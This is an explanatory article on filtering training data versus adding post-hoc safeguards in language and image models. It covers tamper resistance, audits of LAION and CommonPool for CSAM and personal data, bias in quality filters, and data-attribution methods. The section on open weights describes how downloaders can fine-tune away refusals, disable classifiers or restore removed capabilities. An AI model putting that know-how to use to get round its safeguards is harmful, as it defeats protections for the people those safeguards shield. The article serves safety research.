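# Filtering Training Data versus Adding Safeguards Afterwards: What Each Controls in a Generative Model

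## How training data and later safeguards each shape a model's output

A generative model learns patterns from a very large collection of examples, called a training corpus, and uses them to produce new text, images or other media. Language models, used in chatbots, generate text, while text-to-image models, used in image generators, turn written descriptions into pictures. Both can produce harmful material, from weapons instructions to sexual images of children, and developers try to prevent this in two broad ways. The first is data filtering, which removes or masks chosen material in the corpus before the model learns from it. The second is to train on the corpus as it stands and add post-hoc safeguards, also called guardrails. These include any measure applied after the main round of training, such as teaching the model to refuse or checking its output before the user receives it.

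Most developers use some of both. The two act on different things, though, and the difference goes back to how a model learns.

### Learning from text and from captioned images

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the words "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and smaller shares on thousands of other tokens. The training program then computes a loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "participants", the loss is $-\ln 0.08$, or about 2.5, whereas a probability of 50% would have given a loss of about 0.7.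 The program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write text, the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Nobody has to label the training text, because the text itself contains the right answers, so a corpus can be very large. The lack of labels also means that the loss formula is the same for a soup recipe and a bomb-making manual, and training makes whatever is in the corpus more probable in the output. What the model learns is spread across its weights, so there is no file to delete. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it.

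Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, describe the three parts of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of these models. A text encoder turns the user's written prompt into numbers. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller numerical form and expands them again. The denoising network sits between the two and learns to map text to images.

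To train that network, the program takes an image with its caption, adds random noise to the image, and has the network estimate the noise from the noisy image and the caption. The loss, as *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) sets it out, is the squared distance between truth and estimate, in simplified notation

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of it, $x_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, and $c$ the caption. Generation runs the other way. The network starts from pure noise and removes a little of what it estimates to be noise at each step, with the prompt in place of the caption, until a picture remains.

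Captions therefore tie words to appearances. Many come from alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image for screen readers. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used alt-text to assemble nearly six billion image-caption pairs in *LAION-5B*. Alt-text often describes an image poorly, and newer projects replace much of it. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026), for example, reports training on 137 million pairs from public datasets, after filtering out unsafe prompts and low-quality images and having another model rewrite many of the captions.

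According to Creţu and colleagues, developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and reuse an existing text encoder and autoencoder. Filtering the captioned images therefore does not change what the text encoder learned from its own data.

### From web crawl to product

Few developers publish every step from raw web pages to a finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage. The team collected and cleaned web pages, academic PDFs and other sources, removed duplicates, and pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In the next stage, midtraining, it used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. It then trained the models briefly on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but has had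 little training as an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The model learns from sample answers in supervised fine-tuning, from pairs of better and worse answers in preference tuning, and from rewards for good results in reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, about 47 of 56 days went into producing the base model and about 9 into post-training. This split can make filtering mistakes slow to fix, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that a filter let too much through, and the remedy may be to retrain from scratch.

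The last step is to build a system around the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing.

Interventions are possible all along this path:

- **Corpus filtering** acts before pretraining. It has to extend to the midtraining data as well, since a model can pick up in the later stage what the developer kept out of the earlier one.
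- **A changed training objective** acts during pretraining. The developer leaves a document in the corpus but alters what the model learns from it, for example by leaving selected tokens out of the loss.
- **Refusal training** acts in post-training. The model practises declining harmful requests, and human raters or automated graders reward it for doing so. Developers often add adversarial training, which means collecting prompts that defeat the refusals and training against them.
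- **Unlearning** also acts in post-training, but its target is the capability itself. Circuit breaking, a method often used for this purpose, trains small additions to the network so that harmful text produces scrambled internal activity while harmless text produces the same activity as before.
- **Steering during generation** changes an output while it is forming. The image model that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, propose edits only the harmful regions of a picture as it takes shape, where a conventional filter would block the whole picture.
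- **Classifiers on inputs and outputs** sit outside the model and block what they flag.

An image generator's classifier can check the prompt or the finished picture, but each option has a drawback. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) points out that a prompt check does not account for how a particular model will render the prompt, while a check on the finished picture comes only after the system has used the compute to generate it. Wukong's detector runs partway through generation, using the output of the first denoising steps, which already fix the layout of the image.

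### What survives when the weights are public

The owner of a closed-weight model keeps its parameters private and lets people use it only through a service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and change it. Most developers who release weights still keep their training data private; Olmo 3 is one exception. Some owners of closed-weight models let customers fine-tune them through the service, which gives customers some ability to modify the model without access to its weights.

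Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

| Intervention | Where it resides | What a downloader can do about it |
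|---|---|---|
| Corpus filtering | In the weights, as an absence | Teach the model the missing material, which takes data and computing |
| Changed training objective | In the weights | Fine-tune; the effort depends on the method |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Fine-tune it away, often cheaply |
| Unlearning | In the weights | Restore the capability, often with little fine-tuning |
| Steering during generation | Usually in the code that runs the model | Run the model without that code |
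| Input and output classifiers | Outside the model | Leave them out |

The lower rows are hardly in dispute. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model, and mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to switch safeguards off. The upper rows depend on tamper resistance, which is how much further training an adversary needs to restore a capability that a developer removed or suppressed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, while its own models, pretrained on filtered text, withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

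Results like this have influenced policy documents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls measures taken before the weights exist "uniquely durable" because a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks data curation among the best current methods for keeping a modified model benign, but adds that nobody yet understands which capabilities it works for.

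A user cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never learned, but can teach it to the model. Creţu and colleagues, who filtered images of children out of a training set, found that fine-tuning on 1,000 such images cancelled most of the protection. The contrast with the biology result is probably due partly to the price of the missing material. Photographs of children are much easier to find than expert text on dangerous pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the fairly harmless biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests from which they took their own material.

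### Measuring a filter and measuring its effect

Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 documents, of which 100 are harmful. A filter flags 94 of the harmful documents and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

- **Recall** is the share of the unwanted items that the filter catches: 94 of 100, or 94%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are unwanted: 94 of 589, or 16%.

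Precision is so low because harmful documents are rare. Even a small error rate on the harmless majority produces more false positives than true catches, so the developer throws away about five good documents for each bad one. Six harmful documents stay in. The 94% figure is realistic. The best of more than twenty methods for detecting children in images achieved it in tests by Creţu and colleagues, but at that rate it would still miss millions of images of children in a dataset of billions. A developer can usually raise recall by accepting more false positives. O'Brien and colleagues did so deliberately, and their simplest filter dropped 8.42% of all pretraining documents.

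Recall and false positive rate can also be used to measure post-hoc safeguards. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. If Beam is treated as a filter for harmful requests, its recall is 88.9% and its false positive rate is 18.5%.

A filter's recall gives little information about how removing the data affects the model. To measure that effect, researchers run an ablation, in which they train otherwise identical models with and without some component, in this case part of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, each on 550 billion tokens. Because filtering leaves less text, the filtered models went through the remaining text slightly more than once to match the token count. Otherwise, a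 lower biology score might only have reflected less training. Partly because ablations at this scale are expensive, they usually use models much smaller than commercial ones.

Testing for the harm itself is also often illegal or dangerous, so researchers measure a harmless proxy instead. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless to know. Creţu and colleagues could not lawfully generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so they tested whether models could generate images of a child wearing glasses.

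Multiple-choice scores can be a misleading proxy for what a model knows. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting their scores to drop, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

### Three routes to a harmful output

Learned content is output in which the model reproduces or applies something from its training data, such as a laboratory protocol. Data filtering suits this case best because the harmful text is specific enough for a filter to find and remove. Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

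A generative model can combine things it saw only separately in training. United States law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, and Creţu and colleagues point out that a model may learn the two elements of this definition from different, individually lawful pictures. Filtering out every abusive image would therefore leave that ability in place. To block it, the developer would have to remove one of the two elements from the training data, which would also remove many legitimate uses. It is less clear how far language models do something similar, and Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

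A user can supply information that was filtered out of the training data by pasting a document into the prompt, connecting the model to a search tool or uploading a photograph. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by asking models 1,000 biology questions with and without the abstract of the relevant scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them resistant even with the abstract, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

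A person who can find a dangerous document through a search tool could have read it without the model, as O'Brien and colleagues also mention. That is some reassurance for text, but less for images. When someone uploads an ordinary photograph of a real person and gets back a sexual one, the model has added content that was not in the upload. This harm depends on the uploaded face, what the model has learned about bodies, and its ability to combine the two.

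How much of a model's harmful output comes from its training data therefore depends on how each harm arises. If the model learned the harmful content directly, what matters is how complete a filter must be and how much retraining would undo its effect. If the model composes the harm from separate ingredients, what matters is whether removing any one of them would prevent the harm without unacceptable side effects. Filtering cannot remove what the user supplies, so control in that case depends on how much the post-hoc safeguards catch and whether anyone can switch them off.

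## Auditing a large image-text corpus

Developers need to know what is in a corpus before they can filter it, but nobody can look at several billion pictures. Most of what the public knows comes from audits of three open collections. The German non-profit LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 and the much larger LAION-5B in 2022. Another team released CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, in 2023. All three draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages. Few companies disclose what they train on, so outsiders cannot audit commercial corpora in the same way.

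Each entry in the collections consists of a web address, a caption and some metadata, so anyone who wants the image has to download it from the original site. An auditor can search the captions quickly, but downloading the images is slow, and some become unavailable over time. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded part of CommonPool in April 2025 and found that 21.4% of the links failed, although all of them had worked two years earlier. Some sites had shut down, and others now blocked the download program. A model trained on CommonPool in 2023 may therefore have learned from images that an auditor can no longer see.

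### What a random sample can show

The simplest method is to inspect a random sample of entries and use it to estimate the total for the whole corpus. To estimate how much personal information CommonPool holds, Hong and colleagues used its smallest official version, a random 0.1% of the whole. Its 12.8 million pairs were too many to read, so they used software to find candidates. One program extracted the text visible inside each image, and another flagged names, card numbers and similar details. The second program often flagged random strings of digits as account numbers, so the team checked the flagged items by eye.

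To count résumés, the team started with a keyword search that returned 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 downloaded successfully. Removing illegible and obviously fake documents left 805. The team then looked for each person online and kept a document only if a public profile or news item matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year, which left 168. The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, so the full collection should hold about 168,000 such résumés, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The estimate is probably too low, because the search used English keywords and the online check would have missed anyone without a public profile.

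The same audit found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. It also tested a safeguard in CommonPool's download program, which by default blurs faces that an algorithm marked in advance. Hong and colleagues estimate that the algorithm missed real faces in at least 100 million images. It had marked faces in 119 of a group of 139 pictures that showed faces and had captions or text linking a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation.

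Random sampling works well for things that turn up dozens of times in the sample. It is much weaker as evidence that something is absent. Suppose an auditor inspects $n$ random pairs and finds no example of some kind of image. If a fraction $p$ of the corpus is of that kind, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

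If an auditor checks a sample of 100,000 images and finds no illegal ones, the upper bound on the illegal share is 0.003%. LAION (2023) put the size of its datasets at more than 5.85 billion entries, so at that bound they could still contain about 175,000 illegal images.

Known illegal images are much rarer than this. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links to suspected CSAM from LAION-5B, roughly one entry in 2.6 million. A random sample would need nearly eight million pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditors looking for something this rare have to search for it directly.

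### Hateful captions and the image filter

In an early audit, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found pornography, explicit images and malign stereotypes in LAION-400M. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The researchers drew 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en.

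Birhane and colleagues ran every caption through pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier that gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. A caption failed if any score exceeded 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger LAION-2B-en, a relative increase of about 15%. They report a more cautious 12%, based on comparing the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger one's. The larger dataset also had a higher failure rate at every other threshold they tried.

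It is less clear that size itself was responsible. Birhane and colleagues offer two possible explanations: the later scrape may have reached poorer parts of Common Crawl, and LAION had relaxed its rule on how closely a caption must match its image. Wanting more data could lead to both, but a team could in principle enlarge a dataset without doing either. It is safer to conclude that an audit of a small corpus is a poor guide to a larger one. Scaling up from LAION-400M would have predicted at most 7.1 million failing captions in LAION-2B-en, but sampling LAION-2B-en directly gave an estimate of at least 7.9 million.

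All these figures depend on what one classifier labels as hateful. It flagged a caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs, with a hatefulness score of 0.90. Readers would disagree about whether that is hateful or ordinary campaign material. Earlier research found that classifiers of this type flag tweets in African-American English more often than others, so the errors are probably uneven across dialects. The classifier processes only text, so it misses abusive images with bland captions.

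Conversely, an image classifier can miss hateful captions. LAION gives each entry a score estimating how likely its picture is to be NSFW ("not safe for work", mostly meaning sexual) and recommends a cut-off of 0.5. It reported 96.1% accuracy for this classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled images. Birhane and colleagues applied the cut-off to their sample and checked the captions again. Captions were probably hateful in 6.25% of the entries the image filter would remove and 0.24% of those it would keep.

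The paper describes the hateful captions left after image filtering as trace amounts. That is fair as a share of the corpus, but roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions would have survived, because their overall rate was about 0.34% and most entries pass the image filter. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women but were paired with inoffensive pictures. A developer who wants to catch such pairs has to check the text as well as the image.

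### Matching against known illegal images

Most institutions in the United States may not lawfully view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to confirm what it is. Investigators instead compare fingerprints of the images in the corpus, called hashes, with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations compile from images they have already identified.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, turns a file into a short string of characters. Identical files always give the same string, and different files almost never share one by accident. But changing a single pixel, or saving the picture again at another quality, produces a completely different string.

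A perceptual hash tries to give similar pictures similar fingerprints. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, describe a common version, which they used to find duplicates in their own dataset:

1. The program converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. A discrete cosine transform then expresses the small image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail.
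3. The program keeps the 64 values for the broadest patterns and replaces each with a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is above or below the median.

The result is a 64-bit fingerprint, and the distance between two images is the number of bits on which they differ. Copies that differ only in size or compression are close together, but a flipped or cropped copy can be as far from the original as an unrelated picture. Unrelated pictures can also be close together. Aubin and colleagues found that photographs of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, were only one bit apart. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that investigators commonly use for CSAM, has a different design and may not fail on the same images. No hash can be used to find an abusive image that nobody has yet put on a list.

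David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used both kinds of hash on LAION-5B in 2023. He began in September, according to Fortune (2023), after another researcher told him about suspicious keywords in the captions. Thiel started with entries that LAION's own classifier had tagged as unsafe, submitted their URLs to PhotoDNA, and sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) for confirmation.

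To find images missing from the lists, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, added image classifiers and a nearest-neighbour search. The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each picture so that similar pictures have similar numbers. It starts from a confirmed image and retrieves the entries with the closest embeddings. It can find images that no organisation has catalogued if they resemble a starting image, but it also returns many innocent lookalikes that someone then has to rule out. In one segment of LAION-5B, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

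404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. He called the number a significant undercount. This is plausible because he concentrated on images that a classifier had already flagged as unsafe, and he could not match images whose links had died since the original scrape.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023 and spent eight months on a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks such material, and 3,114 from Thiel. LAION had computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes for its own entries in early 2023, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed the 2,236 matches, along with links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information. About 5.5 billion pairs remained.

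LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and cites it to rebut claims of many thousands of links. The figure is a reasonable upper bound on working links to the exact files on those lists, since many of the matched links are probably dead. It does not bound the amount of CSAM in the dataset, because LAION compared exact hashes, which miss both new images and resized copies of listed ones. This limitation seems substantial, judging by LAION's own figures. The lists from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation produced 1,129 and 18 matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links came from Thiel's hashes alone. Some of those may have been harmless, because his list included suspected images, but without his work LAION would have removed only about half as many links.

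Re-LAION also comes in two versions with broader filtering. One removes 65 million entries that have an NSFW score above 0.95 and text containing suspicious keywords. The stricter version removes all 176 million entries scoring above 0.45. Neither release can remove copies of the old dataset that people already have. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points to this difficulty with open datasets, whose images are spread across thousands of websites with no central host. LAION suggests that people who still have the old version compare it with the new one and delete any entries the new one lacks. Because those include tens of millions of ordinary entries, the comparison does not reveal which few links were illegal.

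### Amazon's million reports

Companies can run the same checks before they train. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that in 2025 it detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM in public web data it was collecting for its models. It removed all of them before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376. The other 1,093,671 (99.6%) were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

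By then the reports had caused confusion. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it in its reports. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in the whole of 2024, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of those came from Amazon. For six months, journalists and politicians took the total as a measure of how much abuse material people were making with AI.

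Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) and related coverage corrected this in January 2026. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had ticked the box because it found the files while building an AI model. Pfefferkorn calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon's reports made up 78% of the half-year total. She had interviewed NCMEC and technology companies the year before and knew that companies ticked the box for many different reasons, including a user's attempt to upload an existing illegal image.

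Pfefferkorn at first thought all 380,000 were known images of real victims. Within a day she added that Amazon had deliberately set a loose matching threshold and that many reports probably involved no CSAM. Amazon's review in April showed how many of them did not involve any. According to NCMEC, the reports did not include the file or its hash, which made them useless for finding victims.

Amazon's loose threshold was defensible for filtering, because missing an image of abuse matters much more than losing a million harmless pictures to a company that collects web data on this scale. But the threshold is a bad one for sending reports to an organisation that has to act on them. The 4,376 confirmed items also can't be used to estimate how common CSAM is on the web, because Amazon did not say how many files it had scanned.

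### What quality filters keep and discard

Most of what developers discard from a web corpus is removed for reasons unrelated to safety. They usually start by checking that each caption describes its picture. LAION and DataComp, a research benchmark that used CommonPool as its raw material, did this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that produces similar embeddings for a picture and a fitting description. A program measures the similarity between each pair's embeddings and discards pairs that score below a threshold. LAION used a threshold of 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, while DataComp kept the best-scoring 30% of pairs. For LAION-5B, CLIP filtering cut about 50 billion pairs to fewer than six billion.

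Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined which pairs DataComp's filter discarded. They inferred who or what a pair depicted from its caption, image and source website. The filter was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and favoured material about Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the raw data, so filtering made an existing imbalance worse, which the team calls exclusion amplification. The filter kept pairs from stock-photo sites and American and British news sites at well above the average rate. Pornography also fared well to some extent, since large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites passed both the NSFW filter and CLIP.

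CLIP only measures how well a caption matches an image, so a filter based on it can let through a pornographic image with a crude caption. In their 2021 audit, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe constructed examples in which a racist or misogynist caption would pass the filter while a reasonable one would fail.

A later stage often selects for beauty. LAION's aesthetics predictor assigns each image a score, and LAION used it to extract a set of about 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5 from LAION-5B, with a much smaller set of about 625,000 scoring at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on data selected in this way. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, tested whether particular words appeared more often than chance in the captions of the top-scoring images. They used pointwise mutual information,

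$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{word and score} \ge 6.5)}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{score} \ge 6.5)},$$

which is zero if the word makes no difference, positive if captions with the word are over-represented among the top scores, and negative if they are under-represented.

"Woman" or "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms tested, and appeared in 15,706 of the top captions. Terms for men had negative values, as did terms for LGBTQ+ people. "Gay" or "gays" appeared 102 times, "lesbian" or "lesbians" 20 times, and "non-binary" never. Captions that mention Jews or Muslims were also removed more often than those that mention Christians, Hindus or Buddhists. These word counts are an imperfect guide to who is in the pictures. For instance, caption writers rarely mention that a person is white, and often use the word to describe objects such as walls.

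To avoid depending on captions, Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the museum's 13,054 Islamic works, 13,269 Egyptian works or 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5. This may be partly because the predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures than to photographs of objects, since none of the museum's Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either. But the taste of the people whose ratings trained the predictor, mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, also seems to play a part. Among modern painters, the median score was 7.09 for the Paris street scenes of Édouard Cortès and 5.51 for Picasso.

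### Safety filtering in a current dataset

MONET, the 2026 dataset in which Aubin and colleagues tested perceptual hashes, shows how developers now combine these methods. The team at Jasper Research started with 2.9 billion pairs, most of them from LAION-2B-en and a similar collection, COYO. From these two sources, they first dropped every image that was smaller than 512 × 512 pixels or had a LAION aesthetics score below 5.0. About 91 million images remained, so the team had removed about 97% of the material from these sources before running any safety check of its own. The aesthetic threshold is not neutral, since the median image in 15 of the Metropolitan Museum's 19 departments would fail it.

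After adding smaller collections and synthetic images, the team had a pool of 121.1 million. Safety filtering then went as follows:

- **Cross-checking with Re-LAION.** The team kept a LAION image only if it also appeared in the stricter cleaned release, which removed 1.29 million.
- **Three image classifiers.** They ran two public NSFW detectors and one of their own, and removed an image if any of the three flagged it. This took out another 1.19 million.
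- **A nearest-neighbour check.** They took a small set of NSFW images and inspected the 100 nearest neighbours by eye, and found nothing harmful.

The pool shrank by 2.1%, to 118.6 million. Removing duplicates, watermarks and stock photographs then left a final dataset of 103.8 million.

Removing an image when any one of the three detectors flags it raises recall, because the detectors make different mistakes. If each missed 10% of unsafe images independently of the others, only one unsafe image in a thousand would get past all three. Real detectors tend to miss the same images, so the true figure is probably higher, but Aubin and colleagues do not measure it. Combining detectors this way also raises the false positive rate. Of the two public detectors, Bumble's flagged nude sculptures and paintings near its cut-off, and many of the images flagged by the other were only mildly unsafe or not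 clearly unsafe.

The nearest-neighbour check adds only a little reassurance. It covers only images close to a few chosen ones, and because the inspected images were not a random sample, the 3/n rule cannot be used to derive a bound from the clean result. The Re-LAION step applies the hash lists only to the LAION images, so the 18.5 million images from COYO went through the classifiers but had no comparable check. MONET's captions are probably better than its predecessors', because vision-language models wrote new ones from the pictures, and a developer who trains on these avoids most of the hateful alt-text. The team still advises anyone who builds on the dataset to put a safety classifier on the finished model's output.

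### Presence in a corpus and effect on a model

Even a perfect audit would show only what the corpus contains. The 1,008 validated CSAM entries in LAION-5B were about one in every 5.8 million. The dataset also held far more legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children, which a model could combine. Thiel wanted to learn how far CSAM in the training data had contributed to what such models generate, but counting entries cannot separate its effect from that of the lawful material.

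Auditors also often cannot tell whether a model was trained on a particular entry, because developers train on filtered subsets and some of the links are dead by the time they download the images. Repetition matters too, since a model is more likely to reproduce an image it has seen many times. The roughly 168,000 résumés in CommonPool are a privacy problem wherever someone copies them, but Hong and colleagues note that their presence does not guarantee that a model will leak them. Researchers would also need an ablation to learn how much less biased a model would be without the hateful captions in LAION-400M, because the rate of those captions does not show this.

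## Measuring how much of a behaviour comes from the data

The quantity that an ablation measures has an exact definition. Write $D$ for the corpus, $S$ for a slice of it, $A$ for the training procedure, and $f$ for a score that measures the behaviour, such as accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge. The effect of the slice is

$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(A(D))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(A(D \setminus S))\big],$$

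where $D \setminus S$ is the corpus without the slice and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random choices in training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Everything else stays the same. Data attribution means estimating effects like this one, for whole slices or for single examples.

### Designing an ablation

The two runs of an ablation should use the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues matched the counts by repeating some of the remaining text. Another option is to replace the removed documents with new ones, which also keeps the rest of the corpus in its original order.

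Both models should start from the same initial weights and read their shared documents in the same order, because a difference in either can change the score. Small differences can still grow during training, so researchers should repeat the comparison with several random seeds. If scores from identical corpora have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a 1-point effect from a single pair of runs could easily be luck. Averaging five runs on each side reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.6 points.

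Scores also need a baseline, since random guessing gets about half the answers right on a test with two options. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not. The largest model trained on the full corpus preferred the correct sentence in 86% of 100 pairs, and its filtered counterpart in 54%. Filtering cut the raw score by little more than a third, but it removed 32 of the 36 points above chance. The removed sentences therefore account for nearly all of the full model's ability on this test.

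Facts were much harder to remove. The team trained another model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, occur together at least ten times. They then removed the sentences that mention both entities of a fact the model had learned, along with many that mention only one, and trained again. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

This small net change combines much larger losses and gains. The full model answered about 660 of the facts correctly. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong but still answered about 400 correctly, despite the removal of their most direct evidence. It also correctly answered about 160 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, removing Warsaw as a competing answer can lead the model to name Prague as the capital of the Czech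 Republic. The filtered model may have retained some facts because the filter missed unusual names for an entity. Noise probably also contributed, since the team used a single seed and trained the two models on their data in different orders.

The compute needed for such ablations grows quickly with the number of slices. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model took 47 days, so testing 100 slices with five seeds each would occupy the same hardware for 64 years. Researchers therefore try to estimate the results of retraining without doing it.

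### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics for this purpose. It computes how the model would change if one example counted very slightly more or less, and extrapolates to removing the example altogether. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$ over $n$ examples. At the minimum the slope is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.
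2. Give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfies $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. The result is $H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Hence $\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
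4. Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which changes the weights by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
5. The chain rule converts this into a change in the measured behaviour:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The last factor describes how training on $z$ changes the weights. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and $\nabla f$ measures how sensitive the behaviour is to each weight.

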